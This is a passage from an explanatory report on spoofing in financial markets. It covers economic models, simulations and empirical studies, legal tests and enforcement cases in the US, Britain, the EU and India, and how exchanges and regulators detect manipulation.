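Fox and colleagues also explain why market makers in American shares don't just withdraw their bids. A market maker that expects a lower price wants to offer shares at $10.00, but the rules forbid it to post an offer at that price while somebody is still bidding there. So it first sells to the remaining bidders, including Ann.

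Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) prove in *Spoofing in Equilibrium* that spoofing can survive even when everybody expects it. In their model, a market maker sets prices that let it break even, and some traders know the share's value. Honest traders sometimes cancel an order for reasons of their own. Some traders can deal with the market maker twice in a row without being recognized, and can spoof by placing an order, cancelling it and then trading in the opposite direction.

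The earlier example of a share worth either $10.10 or $9.90 fits this model. One trader in five knows which, so someone who simply buys pays $10.02. Suppose that one trader in ten is a spoofer and that honest traders cancel half of their first orders. The market maker sees a cancelled sell order followed by a purchase. Out of every 1,000 pairs of orders, 50 follow this pattern because a spoofer wants to buy. Another 108 follow it by coincidence, because one honest trader cancels a sell order and another then buys (900 × ½ × 0.24, where 0.24 is the chance of a sell order followed by a buy order).

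If a spoofer is behind the pattern, the purchase reveals as much as any other and the share is worth $10.02 on average. If two honest traders are behind it, their orders point in opposite directions and the share is worth $10.00. The market maker can't tell the two cases apart, so it charges

(50/158) × $10.02 + (108/158) × $10.00 ≈ $10.006.

The spoofer pays about 1.4 cents less than an honest buyer, even though the market maker knows exactly how common spoofing is. If three traders in ten were spoofers, the price would be about $10.013 and the saving would be half as large, because cancelled orders would be less believable.

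Williams and Skrzypacz then let traders choose whether to spoof. A trader who does so faces an expected penalty *k*, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The number of spoofers grows until the saving is no bigger than the penalty, which happens when their share of all traders is

β = γ(1 − *B*)(α − *k*)(1 − α²) / 2*k*.

Here α is the fraction of traders who are informed, γ is the chance that an honest trader cancels, and *B* is the fraction of traders who can spoof. The model scales prices so that the share is worth either 1 or −1, and the formula applies as long as the resulting β is between 0 and *B*.

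The formula gives zero when α equals *k* and when α equals 1, so spoofing is most common in between. When few traders are informed, orders barely move the price, so a false order has little effect. When nearly all traders are informed, a sell order followed by a purchase looks suspicious, because informed traders would all be on the same side. Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that spoofing should be most common in markets of intermediate liquidity, where a trader can move the price without looking suspicious.

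Spoofing also increases with γ, because a spoofer's cancellation looks less suspicious when honest traders cancel often. Without honest cancellations, the market maker would ignore cancelled orders and spoofing would stop working.

The model simplifies real trading. Its traders use market orders that they can cancel, because a full limit order book with informed traders is too complicated to solve on paper. Its spoofers also cancel before they trade, while real ones often cancel afterwards. But the central argument doesn't depend on these details. Spoofers can hide false orders among sincere ones as long as some sincere orders carry information and traders sometimes cancel them.

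### Spoofing in simulated markets

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated spoofing in a market with an order book. Some traders ignore the book and set their prices from their own estimate of the share's value and a random margin. Others use recent orders to estimate how likely a bid or an offer is to trade at each price, then choose the price with the highest expected profit. The spoofer keeps a large false bid one tick below the best bid.

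Suppose that a trader who learns from the order book values a share at $10.05. Of eight recent bids at $9.99, six traded, so the trader estimates that a new bid at that price has a 75% chance of trading. The estimate for a bid at $10.01 is 90%. The lower bid has an expected profit of 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 cents and the higher one 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 cents, so the trader bids $9.99. If a spoofer adds ten bids at $9.99 that never trade, the estimated chance at that price drops to 6 in 18 and the expected profit to 2 cents, so the trader bids $10.01 instead. Sellers who learn from the book also see more demand and ask for higher prices.

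Wang and Wellman found that the spoofer could push up the price if enough traders learned from the order book, but could not mislead traders who ignored it. When the traders could reconsider their strategies, fewer used the book, but in most of the simulated environments some still did, evidently because its information was useful even though part of it was false. The market therefore remained vulnerable to spoofing, which generally reduced the traders' combined gains.

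This spoofer could react infinitely fast, which is unrealistic, so its false orders never traded. The simulation is good evidence that a false order can move prices, but it can't show how much a real spoofer would earn once some of its false orders traded by accident.

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, simulates a spoofer that returns to the market only about once every 50 time steps and whose false orders sometimes trade. On each visit it bids for 200 shares one tick below the best bid and offers a single share for sale. A market maker supplies liquidity by placing a ladder of orders on each side of its estimate of the share's value. Gu and colleagues created nine markets by varying the gap between the two ladders and the distance between orders within each ladder, and averaged the results over 40,000 runs.

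The study compared three spoofers that were all instructed to place the false bid but priced the single share for sale differently. One used a fixed margin, one used the best margin from a systematic search, and one learned its margin through reinforcement learning. The spoofers with searched and learned margins earned more than the one with a fixed margin and did more harm to other traders.

Spoofing was much less profitable in the most liquid markets and hurt other traders less. With many genuine orders close to the share's value, a false bid had less influence on the price, and the spoofers began to behave more like ordinary traders. They also depended more on returning to the market often, because a spoofer that returns less often is less able to adjust its orders and more likely to have a false order filled.

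Williams and Skrzypacz, by contrast, expect spoofing to become rare at both extremes of liquidity. The difference may arise because their market maker discounts cancelled orders that look like spoofing, whereas the traders in the simulation apply the same learning rule to every order they see. Gu and colleagues also cite an earlier model by Martínez-Miranda and others in which liquidity helps spoofers by letting them complete their trades faster. Very deep markets are probably harder to spoof, but it is less clear whether very thin ones attract the most spoofing.

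### Evidence from real exchanges

Researchers can rarely study spoofing directly, because public data don't show which orders belong to the same trader. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, used Korea Exchange records that covered every order and identified individual accounts. They found investors placing orders that had little chance of trading but made the order book look unbalanced, which earned them substantial extra profits. About half of these orders accompanied day trading.

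The Korean exchange showed traders the total quantity of buy and sell orders, but not the price of every order. Spoofers could therefore place orders far from the market price that looked like genuine demand but carried almost no risk. Spoofing fell sharply after the exchange changed its disclosure rule, which is good evidence that spoofers respond to the balance of risk and reward. Because these spoofers relied on the old rule, their profits may not be a good guide to profits on exchanges that display prices and quantities together.

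The spoofers preferred shares in small companies with volatile prices and less transparent management. This fits the simulation of Gu and colleagues, in which less liquid markets were easier to manipulate.

*Strategic Spoofing Order Trading by Different Types of Investors*, a study of index futures in Taiwan, found that both institutions and individuals spoofed profitably. They spoofed more when trading was heavy and prices were volatile. False buy orders preceded higher prices, and false sell orders preceded lower ones. Trading volume, the bid-ask spread and volatility all rose afterwards. But because spoofers chose moments when the market was already volatile, spoofing may not have caused all of the later volatility.

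In *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) used news of enforcement cases to separate the effects of spoofing from coincidence. With order records that identified each user, they found that spoofing declined after the US Securities and Exchange Commission published such news. The news presumably deters spoofers but has little to do with how volatile a particular share is that week. If volatility falls when spoofing declines for this reason, spoofing was probably contributing to it. They conclude that spoofing makes prices more volatile and less efficient and raises the cost of trading.

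*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) reports that research on Canadian shares supports most of Williams and Skrzypacz's predictions. In the Canadian research, spoofing slowed the flow of information into prices and made prices more volatile, but there was no strong evidence that it widened bid-ask spreads. The claim that spoofing widens spreads therefore rests mainly on theory and the Taiwanese data.

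### Who loses

The immediate losers are usually market makers. In the round trip that Fox and colleagues describe, they sell to the spoofer at the bid and buy back at the ask, so they lose the spread they normally earn. Fox and colleagues argue that spoofing raises no serious question of fairness.

Fox and colleagues object to spoofing because false orders make informed traders harder to spot, so market makers have to charge everyone a wider spread. They are less sure that market makers will also try to recover their direct losses to spoofers, since competition could force them to accept lower profits instead.

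A wider spread hurts people who never noticed the false orders. If it grows from 2.0 to 2.2 cents, a pension fund that buys 100,000 shares at the ask pays about $100 more. That is a small amount for the fund, but investors who trade five million shares a day this way lose $5,000 a day on that one company's shares. Higher trading costs also discourage research into what companies are worth, which makes prices less accurate, and companies may have to pay more to raise money.

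Some bystanders gain, such as an investor who happens to sell while a false bid holds up the price. Informed traders may also gain, because their large orders reveal less when other orders could be false.

*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, models an investor who wants to sell shares and posts false buy orders to get a better price. The investor weighs the extra revenue against the expected loss from a fine, so even a large fine deters little if the regulator seldom catches anyone.

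## What counts as spoofing in law, and whom have regulators caught?

Ann's false offer of 2,000 shares would be illegal in the United States, Britain and the European Union, but the authorities would have to prove different things in each. Under American law, the case would depend mostly on what Ann intended, while under European law it would depend more on how her order affected, or was likely to affect, other people's view of the market.

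### The legal tests

The United States banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. The ban covers futures and similar contracts, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. It forbids anyone to post an order with "the intent to cancel" it before it trades. A trader can break the ban without moving the price or making a profit. The CFTC said in 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough, so someone who carelessly sends orders and then withdraws them isn't spoofing.

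Manipulating a futures price is an older offence than spoofing and much harder to prove. The CFTC has to show that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader intentionally made it so.

The Dodd-Frank ban doesn't cover shares. For those, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on general laws against fraud and manipulation, most of which require scienter, which roughly means intent or recklessness. Prosecutors can also charge spoofers in any market with wire fraud, which covers schemes to cheat people using electronic communications. This lets them prosecute spoofing from before 2010, and if the fraud affected a bank, they have ten years to bring charges instead of the usual five.

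| Law | What the trader did | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban (futures) | Made a bid or an offer | Intended, when placing it, to cancel it before it traded |
| US futures price manipulation | Caused an artificial price | Intended to cause it |
| US securities fraud, Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Used a deceptive or manipulative scheme | Scienter |
| US securities manipulation, Section 9(a)(2) | Created the appearance of active trading, or moved the price, through a series of transactions | Wanted to induce others to trade |
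| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 | Gave, or was likely to give, a false or misleading signal, or set an artificial price | None needed for a regulator's fine |

The rule in the last row has applied across the EU since July 2016, and Britain kept it after leaving. Article 12 specifically covers placing or cancelling orders by algorithm if this disrupts the trading system, makes genuine orders harder to identify or creates a misleading signal about supply or demand. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a practice the regulator accepts. The EU requires its members to treat manipulation as a crime only if it is serious and intentional.

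Suppose Ann uses a badly tested program that keeps posting large offers and withdrawing them whenever her small bid trades. She didn't know the program would do this and never wanted to mislead anyone. An American prosecutor would have no spoofing case against her, but a European regulator could still fine her if the offers gave a false picture of supply.

### Why an iceberg order is legal

An iceberg order also gives other traders the wrong idea about supply and demand, since most of it is invisible. Michael Coscia, whose programs placed large false orders in copper futures, raised this point when he appealed his conviction. He also argued that the ban was unconstitutionally vague because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and nothing in the law distinguished his cancellations from theirs.

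Many traders shared that worry. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* mentions critics who thought the rule's wording was broad enough to cover a lot of legitimate trading.

The federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, disagreed in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). A criminal law is too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials prosecute whomever they like. The court found that this law tells people what it forbids, because Congress defined "spoofing" in brackets right after the word. The law also limits whom officials can prosecute. They can only charge someone if they believe a jury will find that the person intended to cancel the order when placing it, and most traders who cancel orders have no such intention.

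The same reasoning separates a spoof order from an iceberg. When Ann places an iceberg order for 5,000 shares and shows 500, she wants all 5,000 to trade. A fill-or-kill order, which is cancelled unless it fills immediately and completely, is also legal because its owner wants the trade if that condition is met. Coscia's programs cancelled the large orders after a certain number of milliseconds, when any of them began to trade, or when the small order had traded, so there was no situation in which he wanted the large orders to trade.

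Spoofing is harder to distinguish from legitimate trading when the trader is a market maker, which knows that it will cancel nearly every bid it posts. But expecting to cancel an order if prices change is different from intending to cancel it whatever happens. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, who traded precious metals at the bank JPMorgan, tried to use this distinction in their own appeal. They said they intended to cancel their large orders only if the small ones on the other side traded first.

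The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument in *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025). The trial judge had told the jury that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel, and the jury had still convicted the defendants. The appeals court added that a spoofer naturally waits for the genuine order to trade before cancelling the false one, since the false order is there to help the genuine one trade. The distinction depends on whether the trader wanted to trade on the large order or to use it to move the market. One practical test is whether the trader would be pleased if somebody accepted the order, as an honest trader would be.

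Spoofers have also argued that their orders were real because anybody quick enough could have traded with them. A court in Texas accepted a similar argument in 2009, when it dismissed charges over propane trading because the defendants had been willing and able to honour every bid. The Chicago court thought Coscia's case was different because he had built a program to avoid trading on the orders in question. In later cases it held that an order is deceptive if it signals an intention to trade that its owner doesn't have. Justia's *United States v. Bases* (2023) summarizes one of these cases, in which the court upheld the convictions of two other precious-metals traders and noted that people on the exchange assume every order is genuine.

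The JPMorgan traders then argued that nobody had lied to their counterparties about the contracts themselves, since someone who bought gold futures got those futures at the agreed price. The court rejected this argument, relying on a Supreme Court decision from a few months earlier, which held that using a significant lie to obtain somebody's money can be fraud even if the victim suffers no economic loss.

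### How prosecutors prove intent

American courts let juries infer a trader's intent from circumstances, because nobody can observe it directly. The best witness in Coscia's case was his programmer, Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. Coscia had also told the CFTC that, after watching the screen for a long time, he noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. This is the order-book imbalance effect, which he seems to have discovered by himself. When investigators asked why the programs cancelled large orders that were at risk of trading but not small ones, he said that somebody had just programmed them that way.

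The trading records were damaging too. Prosecutors compared how often each trader's large and small orders traded.

| Trader | Genuine orders that traded | Alleged spoof orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Coscia, Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

(The figures for Smith and Nowak are percentages of contracts in 100 selected episodes. Their wider trading followed the same pattern.)

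The contrast between the columns is much stronger evidence than a low percentage in the last column by itself, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. An exchange official testified that traders normally send orders of similar size and cancel them at a single rate, whereas Coscia sent orders of two sizes and cancelled them at very different rates. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times as big as his average trade, while the ratio for others was between 0.9 and 2.6.

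Smith and Nowak entered their orders by hand, so there was no program to examine. The prosecution relied on three former colleagues who had themselves admitted spoofing. One of them, John Edmonds, said that Smith and Nowak had spoofed several times a day and taught him how to do it. He also remembered Smith complaining when someone traded with a false order. Another, Christian Trunz, said he saw Smith throw his glasses at the screen for the same reason. Trunz also said that Nowak coached him before a compliance review to remember that they had intended to trade every order.

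In the chat messages that the appeals court describes, the traders discussed orders they wanted to fill. Prosecutors set these messages beside records of the same traders placing large orders in the opposite direction and quickly cancelling them. The messages helped show which orders were genuine.

A cooperating witness has an obvious reason to please the prosecution, and the jury wasn't easily persuaded. It reported a deadlock after a week, but later convicted both men of fraud, attempted price manipulation and spoofing, and acquitted them of conspiracy.

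Christopher Jordan, another former JPMorgan trader, confessed more directly to the FBI that he had tried to mislead the market and beat the algorithms by placing orders he intended to cancel. He had sworn the opposite to the CFTC in 2010. He also told the FBI he hadn't thought it was wrong, but the judge kept that statement from the jury. The appeals court agreed with the judge, because ignorance of the law is no defence to wire fraud.

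Other juries have been less willing to convict. In 2018 a jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious-metals trader at UBS. The next year prosecutors dropped their case against Jitesh Thakkar, who had written software for a spoofer, after the jury failed to reach a verdict.

### The American cases

The table lists the best-known American cases, along with a few recent ones.

| Defendant | Market and period | Outcome |
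|---|---|---|
| Michael Coscia | Commodity and other futures, 2011 | $2.8 million to the CFTC (2013); three years in prison (2016) |
| Navinder Sarao | S&P 500 futures, 2009 to 2015 | Guilty plea and about $38.6 million (2016); time served and a year of home detention (2020) |
| Tower Research Capital | Share index futures, 2012 to 2013 | $67.4 million (2019) |
| JPMorgan | Precious metals and US government bonds, 2008 to 2016 | $920 million (2020) |
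| Gregg Smith | Precious metals, 2008 to 2016 | Two years in prison and a $50,000 fine (2023) |
| Michael Nowak | Precious metals, 2008 to 2016 | A year and a day in prison and a $35,000 fine (2023) |
| Flatiron Futures Traders and Brett Falloon | Share index futures | $200,000 and a 12-month trading ban for Falloon (2025) |
| Logista Advisors and its chief executive | Oil and gas futures, 2020 | CFTC dropped the case (2025) |
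| Mingran Wang | More than 150 foreign companies' shares, 2021 to 2024 | Guilty plea and forfeiture of over $1.3 million (2026) |

Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London and became famous because of the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within minutes. American authorities charged him five years later and said his false sell orders had contributed to the crash. On the day of the crash, those orders were worth up to $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all visible offers in S&P 500 futures.

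The authorities' September 2010 report didn't mention Sarao. It emphasized a fund manager's program that sold 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, with a target of 9% of the market's recent volume and no regard to price or time. Sarao also switched off his layering program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the day's trading in 2017 and thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash.

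Sarao was certainly spoofing, and his orders may have made an already nervous market slightly more fragile. But he used similar methods on many other days when the market didn't crash, so it seems wrong to call him the man who caused the crash.

Three former traders at Tower Research, a large high-frequency trading firm, had spoofed thousands of times. Markets Media's *CFTC Ramps Up Anti-Spoofing* (2018) reports that one of them, Kamaldeep Gandhi, had already agreed to help the CFTC. The agency had just introduced a cooperation programme in which smaller offenders help to convict bigger ones. The CFTC's enforcement director compared this method to prosecutions of organized crime.

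JPMorgan's $920 million is by far the largest sum in the table. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Two Former JPMorgan Precious-Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme* (2022), the sum included penalties, repayment of profits and compensation, and the bank avoided a criminal trial through a deferred prosecution agreement. The Department of Justice's *Former J.P. Morgan Precious Metals Traders Sentenced to Prison* reports that Smith and Nowak's scheme involved tens of thousands of trading sequences over eight years and cost other traders more than $10 million.

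Such estimates of losses are rough. Coscia traded with thousands of anonymous counterparties, and only a few firms could estimate their losses. Their figures ranged from $480 in less than half a second to the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The judge therefore used Coscia's $1.4 million profit in place of the losses when calculating the sentence.

The Logista case tested whether trading patterns alone could prove spoofing (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*, 2025). The CFTC alleged in 2023 that Logista's chief executive had spoofed across hundreds of trades in early 2020. On average, the suspicious orders made up more than 80% of the volume at their price level when he entered them. The firm had settled a case in 2017 over its failure to supervise an employee who spoofed.

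Logista replied that the CFTC had found no documents to support its theory and relied mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures. The firm said its orders were normal for a fast-moving energy market and looked just like other companies' orders. On 15 December 2025, before the judge ruled on this argument, the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently, with each side paying its own costs.

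The dismissal doesn't prove that the orders were genuine. The CFTC may have decided that its evidence was too weak, but by then it was also closing many other cases. Even so, Logista's defence would be hard to rebut in any case that rests on patterns alone. Spoofing works because false orders resemble genuine ones, and a closer resemblance makes it harder to prove from the records.

Wang's case had the kind of evidence that Logista's apparently lacked. The SEC (2026) accused Wang, a day trader in California, of manipulating American depositary receipts, which are certificates that let Americans trade foreign companies' shares. He told investigators that he had tried to raise the price step by step to his advantage. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026), prosecutors counted more than 3,000 instances of manipulation, and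 investigators found notes on his computer about avoiding attention. The notes included a guess that he would most likely face only civil charges, but he pleaded guilty to a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

Wang made about $430 per instance on average. He chose securities that few people traded, where a small order could change the best price, and on two days in January 2023 he accounted for all the trading in one of them. His choice fits the simulations in which spoofing works best in illiquid markets, though prosecutors may also find it easier to identify a spoofer who is almost alone in a market.

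### Britain and the European Union

British and EU regulators have mostly fined spoofers instead of prosecuting them. Britain's FCA, for example, fined Coscia about £598,000 in 2013 for the same kind of trading in oil futures in London, two years before the American jury convicted him.

The largest British penalties were for layering in London-listed shares. The FCA's predecessor fined Swift Trade, a Canadian firm, £8 million for trades in 2007 and 2008. In 2015 the High Court imposed penalties totalling £7.57 million on Da Vinci Invest, another company and three traders.

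Two smaller British cases show that the regulator there has to prove much less about a trader's state of mind than American authorities do. Paul Walter, a bond trader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, posted bids that other firms' algorithms followed, sold to those firms at the higher price and cancelled his bids. The FCA fined him £60,090 in 2017 and called his conduct negligent, not deliberate. In 2020 it fined Corrado Abbattista, a fund manager, £100,000 and banned him from the industry for placing large misleading orders. It found that he knew his orders might be manipulative and recklessly placed them anyway. Negligence or recklessness of this sort would not support a charge under the American spoofing ban.

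In 2015 France's market regulator, the AMF, fined the high-frequency trading firm Virtu €5 million for the way a company it had acquired placed and cancelled orders in French shares in 2009. A court later reduced the fine. In 2019 the AMF fined Morgan Stanley €20 million for conduct that involved no false orders. It found that the bank's traders had bought French government bond futures to push up the price of the bonds, which they then sold.

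### When the trades are real

In the most important recent dispute about such trading, India's market regulator, SEBI, temporarily barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the country's markets on 3 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the firm had made $4.3 billion in India in a little over two years. SEBI classed 48.4 billion rupees of this, then worth about $570 million, as unlawful gains.

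The case concerns the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and options whose value depends on the index's level at expiry. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) explains that SEBI identified 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 on which Jane Street allegedly distorted the index to benefit its options.

SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* describes two strategies and uses 17 January 2024 to illustrate the first. SEBI says Jane Street spent about 44 billion rupees on bank shares and futures that morning, which pushed the index up. At the same time, it took an options position about seven times as large that would profit if the index fell. It sold the shares and futures later that day and, by SEBI's calculation, lost about 0.6 billion rupees on them but made about 7.3 billion on the options. In the second strategy,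 which SEBI calls "extended marking the close", the firm allegedly traded heavily in one direction late in the day to influence the index's closing level.

Jane Street bought and sold real shares, and nobody claims that it intended to cancel these orders, so a test based on cancellation is useless here. SEBI relies instead on the economics of the trades. Informist Media's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation* reports that the firm lost nearly 2 billion rupees on shares and futures over 15 days. SEBI regards these losses as the cost of the scheme and did not subtract them from the unlawful gains. SEBI also says that the firm continued after a warning letter.

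Jane Street denies manipulation and has described the trades as ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying the shares in an index and selling its options when the shares are cheap compared with the options. An arbitrageur expects to lose money on one side of the trade and make more on the other, so the losses alone are weak evidence of manipulation. The difference in size between the two sides is harder to explain, because in a simple arbitrage they should be about equal.

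The firm's lawyers have also argued before the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that bank shares rose or fell regardless of the firm's trading and that some rose while it was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This is weak evidence by itself, since a price can rise for other reasons while somebody's sales hold it back. To measure the firm's effect, one would have to know where the index would have been without its trades, and nobody can observe that.

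The firm's lawyers also argue that the National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department had both examined its trading and found no evidence of manipulation, as Kochuveedan (2026) reports in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. Those investigations covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes the day SEBI chose as its example. SEBI's later analysis may have been better, but the disagreement suggests that manipulation with real trades is hard to recognize even with complete records.

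Jane Street deposited the disputed money and SEBI lifted the ban, but by October 2026 the firm still hadn't resumed trading in India. The current argument is only about the firm's request for complete order logs, including the names of its counterparties. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI called the request "absurd" and said the names are irrelevant because it hasn't accused anyone of colluding with the firm. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents on 21 October 2026. SEBI told the tribunal that the case was still at the investigative stage, so there is no final finding against the firm.

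Manipulation through real trades can also be hard to prosecute under American law. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a cryptocurrency token with his own purchases and borrowed about $110 million against his holdings. A jury convicted him, but in 2025 a judge overturned the verdict. The judge agreed that he had manipulated the price but found that he had made no false statement to the lending platform, which wire fraud requires (Law360, 2025). Spoofing differs because posting the order implies something false.

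### What the number of cases can tell us

The CFTC brought about six cases a year for spoofing and other kinds of manipulation from 2009 to 2017, and 26 in 2018. James McDonald, its enforcement director at the time, attributed the increase to better data, tools and staff, and particularly to a decision to move the market surveillance unit into his division. He also set up a task force on spoofing and manipulation.

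The retreat resulted just as clearly from decisions inside the agency. In the year to September 2024 the CFTC announced 58 new cases of all kinds and a record $17.1 billion in penalties and repayments, mostly from cryptocurrency companies. Its summary of the year's main cases included manipulation of fuel prices but no new spoofing case.

By May 2025 the agency had disposed of half its open enforcement matters, several hundred in all, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. It also merged nine task forces into two, neither devoted to spoofing, and moved the surveillance unit back out of the enforcement division. All five commissioners left during the year, and one new commissioner replaced them. The agency still said manipulation was a priority. It settled with Flatiron and Falloon. In December it ended its civil case against Smith and Nowak with consent judgments, under which Smith pays $200,000,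 according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

The number of cases depends on how many people spoof, how likely someone is to notice them and how often the authorities then act. If there were 1,000 spoofers and regulators noticed 2% of them and brought cases against half of those, there would be ten cases. There would also be ten if there were 200 spoofers and regulators noticed 10% and again brought cases against half. The rise from 6 to 26 is therefore compatible with more spoofing, the same amount or less.

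The delay between spoofing and conviction makes the number of cases even harder to interpret. Smith began spoofing at JPMorgan in 2008, but a jury did not convict him until 2022. A single case can also cover anywhere from a few hundred suspicious trades, as with Logista, to tens of thousands, as with JPMorgan's traders.

The people in these cases are probably not typical spoofers. Most repeated the same pattern thousands of times, which made it hard to attribute to chance. In many cases there was also written or spoken evidence from a programmer, a colleague or the trader's own notes. The exchange began to investigate Smith only after another trader complained. Someone who spoofs occasionally, works alone and writes nothing down is much less likely to be caught, and can more easily maintain an innocent explanation when there are few examples to compare.

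In 2024 the CFTC fined JPMorgan's securities business $200 million because its surveillance systems had failed to capture billions of orders.

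## How do exchanges and regulators detect manipulation, and how well?

JPMorgan's missing orders matter because a surveillance system can only search the orders it receives. Exchanges, brokers and regulators all run such systems, but none of them sees the whole market.

### From an order record to a case

If Ann spoofs in the way described earlier, the exchange's record of her messages might look like this.

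| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.000 | Ann bids for 100 shares at $10.00 |
| 0.200 | Ann offers 2,000 shares at $10.02 |
| 0.900 | Ann's bid trades |
| 0.950 | Ann cancels the offer |

The exchange knows which firm sent each message, and often which client. Public data leave this out, so an outsider sees the same events scattered among thousands of messages from other traders. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) treats a spoof as a sequence of four order book states, and notes that many other updates can come between them.

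European exchanges have to keep order records in a standard format for five years, with codes for the client and for the person or algorithm that made the decision. Investment firms report each completed trade to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Orders that never traded matter most in a spoofing case, but a regulator usually has to request records of them from each exchange separately.

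After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators took almost five months to publish an account of that afternoon's trading. In 2012 the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders for shares and listed options. It tracks each order from the customer's broker to the exchange, including any changes, until the order trades or its owner cancels it. Each customer has one code across all brokers, so regulators can combine that customer's activity at several firms.

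The audit trail collects hundreds of billions of records on a typical day, and critics object to its cost and the risk to customers' privacy. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. Regulators can still use a customer's code to follow their trades, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the audit trail's funding plan, and the SEC has been reviewing the audit trail's scope and cost.

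Even complete records can put events in the wrong order if brokers' clocks are out of sync. The audit trail's rules allow those clocks to differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. If Ann's bid trades through one broker and 20 milliseconds later she cancels her offer through a different broker, their records could show the cancellation first. Exchanges' clocks have to be far more accurate, so investigators rely on the exchanges' timestamps where they can.

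The search usually begins with an automatic alert from a program that compares an account's behaviour with a predefined pattern. For spoofing, the program measures things such as how large an order is by the trader's usual standards, how long it stays in the book and what share of such orders the trader cancels. It also checks whether the large orders sit on the opposite side from the trades, and how soon after a trade the trader cancels them. In Ann's case, it would detect that she offered 20 times as many shares as she bid for, and cancelled the offer a twentieth of a second after her bid traded.

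None of this is strong evidence of manipulation if it happens only once. A market maker that has just bought 100 shares may have good reason to withdraw its offer and post a new one, so the rules also check for repetition.

An analyst at the exchange or the broker then looks for an innocent explanation for the alert. News may have come out in that second, or the large order may have been a hedge for a position in another security. The analyst also checks what the trader did on other days and whether anyone has complained. Analysts close most alerts at this stage. Nasdaq said in 2019 that its American surveillance team reviewed more than 750,000 alerts a year, including those for trading errors and unusual price moves.

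If the explanation is unconvincing, a European or British firm has to send its regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. It needs only a reasonable suspicion, and it must not warn the client. Most of these reports in Britain concern insider dealing. American brokers file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury, while the exchanges and FINRA can investigate and fine their own members. In 2010, FINRA fined nine traders at Trillium Brokerage Services for spoofing.

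Unlike an analyst, the regulator's investigators can demand chat messages and recorded calls, interview the trader, read the program's code and collect records from several exchanges. If there is no other evidence of intent, Britain's FCA may infer it from the orders, according to *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024), a paper by consultants. The consultants insist that investigators must be clear about the sample behind any pattern they rely on.

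Suppose an investigator searches a trader's history for large orders that the trader cancelled just after a small order traded on the other side, and finds 100 of them. Reporting that the trader cancelled all 100 would be meaningless, because the investigator searched only for cancelled orders. The investigator has to look at all the trader's large orders, including the ones that traded, and preferably at those of similar traders too.

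In Britain, few of these investigations reach a criminal court. According to an article in the National Law Review, only 12 of the 288 enforcement outcomes the FCA secured in 2018/19 were criminal cases.

### Why most alerts are false

Manipulation is presumably rare, which makes it hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose that one order sequence in 10,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million sequences, the detector would produce the following results.

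| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to find the 95 correct ones.

In general, if π is the share of sequences that are manipulative, *r* the share of those that the detector catches (its recall) and *f* the share of honest sequences that it flags, the share of alerts that are right (its precision) is

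π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

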